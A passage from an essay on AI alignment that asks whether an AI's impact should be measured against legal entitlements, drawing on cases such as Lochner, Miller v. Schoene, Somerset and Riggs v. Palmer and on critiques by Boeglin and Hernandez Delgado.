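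The law professor Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to constitutional law in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court had struck down a law that limited bakers to 10 hours' work a day. Sunstein argued that the judges chose the wrong baseline. They treated the distribution of property and bargaining power under judge-made law as natural, so they saw protecting bakers as interference with a neutral state of affairs. The Court had reversed this view by 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage and described a wage too low to live on as a subsidy from the community to the employer.

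Another case that Sunstein discusses, *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), involved a fungus that lives on red cedars and ruins apple trees. Virginia ordered owners to cut down cedars near orchards. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that doing nothing would also have been a choice, in favour of the cedars. If an AI had looked after a stand of cedars and left them standing, its impact on the orchards, measured against legal entitlements, would have gone from none to large when Virginia passed its law.

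This objection shows that an entitlement baseline is not neutral, but it applies equally to the inaction baseline, because when an AI does nothing, people keep whatever the law has already given them. A designer who wants to avoid relying on existing rights has to decide how wealth and power should be distributed instead, which is an even more political choice. The objection therefore does not by itself favour another baseline, but it does mean that the content of the rights matters.

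Some legal entitlements have been monstrous. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who helped an enslaved person escape owed the slaveholder $1,000 in damages, and could also face a fine and prison. An AI that took this law as its baseline and weighted violations by the damages owed would have had an impact of 1,000 for each person it helped to freedom. Returning someone to slavery would have had an impact of zero, because the law gave the captive no right against it.

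Unjust laws can also lead an AI to ask the wrong person for consent. Before the Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 and 1882, a wife's earnings in England generally belonged to her husband. An AI would have needed his permission, rather than hers, to use the money she earned.

Courts have a partial remedy for foreign laws of this kind, since they may refuse to apply one that violates their own country's basic principles. In *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), an English court freed James Somerset, whom Charles Stewart had bought in Virginia and was holding on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1990, Iraq seized ten aircraft from Kuwait and transferred them by decree to its state airline. Britain's highest court refused to recognise the decree in 2002, so the airline could not rely on it as proof of ownership.

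A designer could copy this exception by giving no weight to a right that seriously violates human rights. Someone would then have to draw up the exceptions, which would require the kind of moral judgement that the legal baseline was supposed to make unnecessary. The courts' exception is also mainly for foreign laws, so it would not have applied to an AI in Virginia in 1850 following Virginia law.

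Boeglin replies that flaws in the law are a reason to reform it for everyone, not to give AI a separate set of rules. This argument is persuasive for ordinary defects, such as a badly drawn zoning law in a working democracy. It is much weaker when the victims have no say in reform. Enslaved people could not vote against the 1850 Act, and many reached safety with the help of people who broke it. An AI designed never to violate a legal entitlement could not have given them that help.

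### Public law or a developer's list

The alternative to the law is usually a list of principles written by a company. Kolt and colleagues argue that law has a better claim to guide AI because the public takes part in making it. In a democracy, people can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Officials and judges often have to give reasons for their decisions, and the losing side can challenge those decisions. Developers mostly decide on their principles in private, although some have asked the public for suggestions. Kolt and colleagues also think the law is better at resolving conflicts between values, because courts have had to do so in real disputes.

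Boeglin makes a similar argument but says it applies most strongly to statutes. An entitlement baseline relies heavily on property and tort law, and judges in English-speaking countries created much of both. He acknowledges other defects in American democracy, including an unelected Supreme Court and electoral districts drawn for partisan advantage, but considers them minor compared with those of the alternatives.

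The argument is weaker across borders, because the carpenters whose profiles Ann collects have no vote in her country. It is also weaker in dictatorships, where people have no real vote. Boeglin suggests that developers could train AI differently for each jurisdiction to respect local values, but he is troubled that an AI could learn to discriminate from countries whose laws require it.

Developers who use public law would still have to decide which bodies of law to include, how to weigh damaged property against a broken promise, and what the AI should do when the law is unclear. But they would have to justify those choices by reference to rules that anyone can read. A carpenter who thinks an AI has ignored her rights could point to a statute, even if she has never seen the company's own principles.

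Katalina Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether having an AI follow the law removes the need to teach it good values. If the AI follows the letter of the law, it may keep to a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, a danger that Bajgar and Horenovsky also saw. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. If the AI follows the spirit of the law, it has to infer a rule's purpose and act on it. She argues that this takes moral or social judgement, so the problem becomes one of value alignment again.

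The American case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) shows both difficulties in a dispute about ownership. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his grandfather's will. The will was valid, and New York's statutes contained no exception for murderers. By the letter of the law, Elmer owned his grandfather's farm, so an AI would have needed his consent to enter it. But the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

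An AI could reach that result without a complete theory of human values. It would need to know the purpose of the rules on wills and the principle against profiting from wrongdoing, which many earlier cases had already applied. Legal interpretation narrows the question in this way, and the AI can learn from judges' recorded answers. Boeglin distinguishes rules that guide the public's conduct from rules for how officials decide cases. A time limit on lawsuits over theft, for instance, governs when courts stop hearing claims, but it doesn't make stealing acceptable if the owner is slow to sue.

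Hernandez Delgado's criticism remains strong in cases with little precedent, which are likely to be common when AI systems do new things. Even in *Riggs*, two judges dissented. They accepted that Elmer had committed murder but thought criminal law had already set his punishment, and that a court had no authority to take away his inheritance as well.
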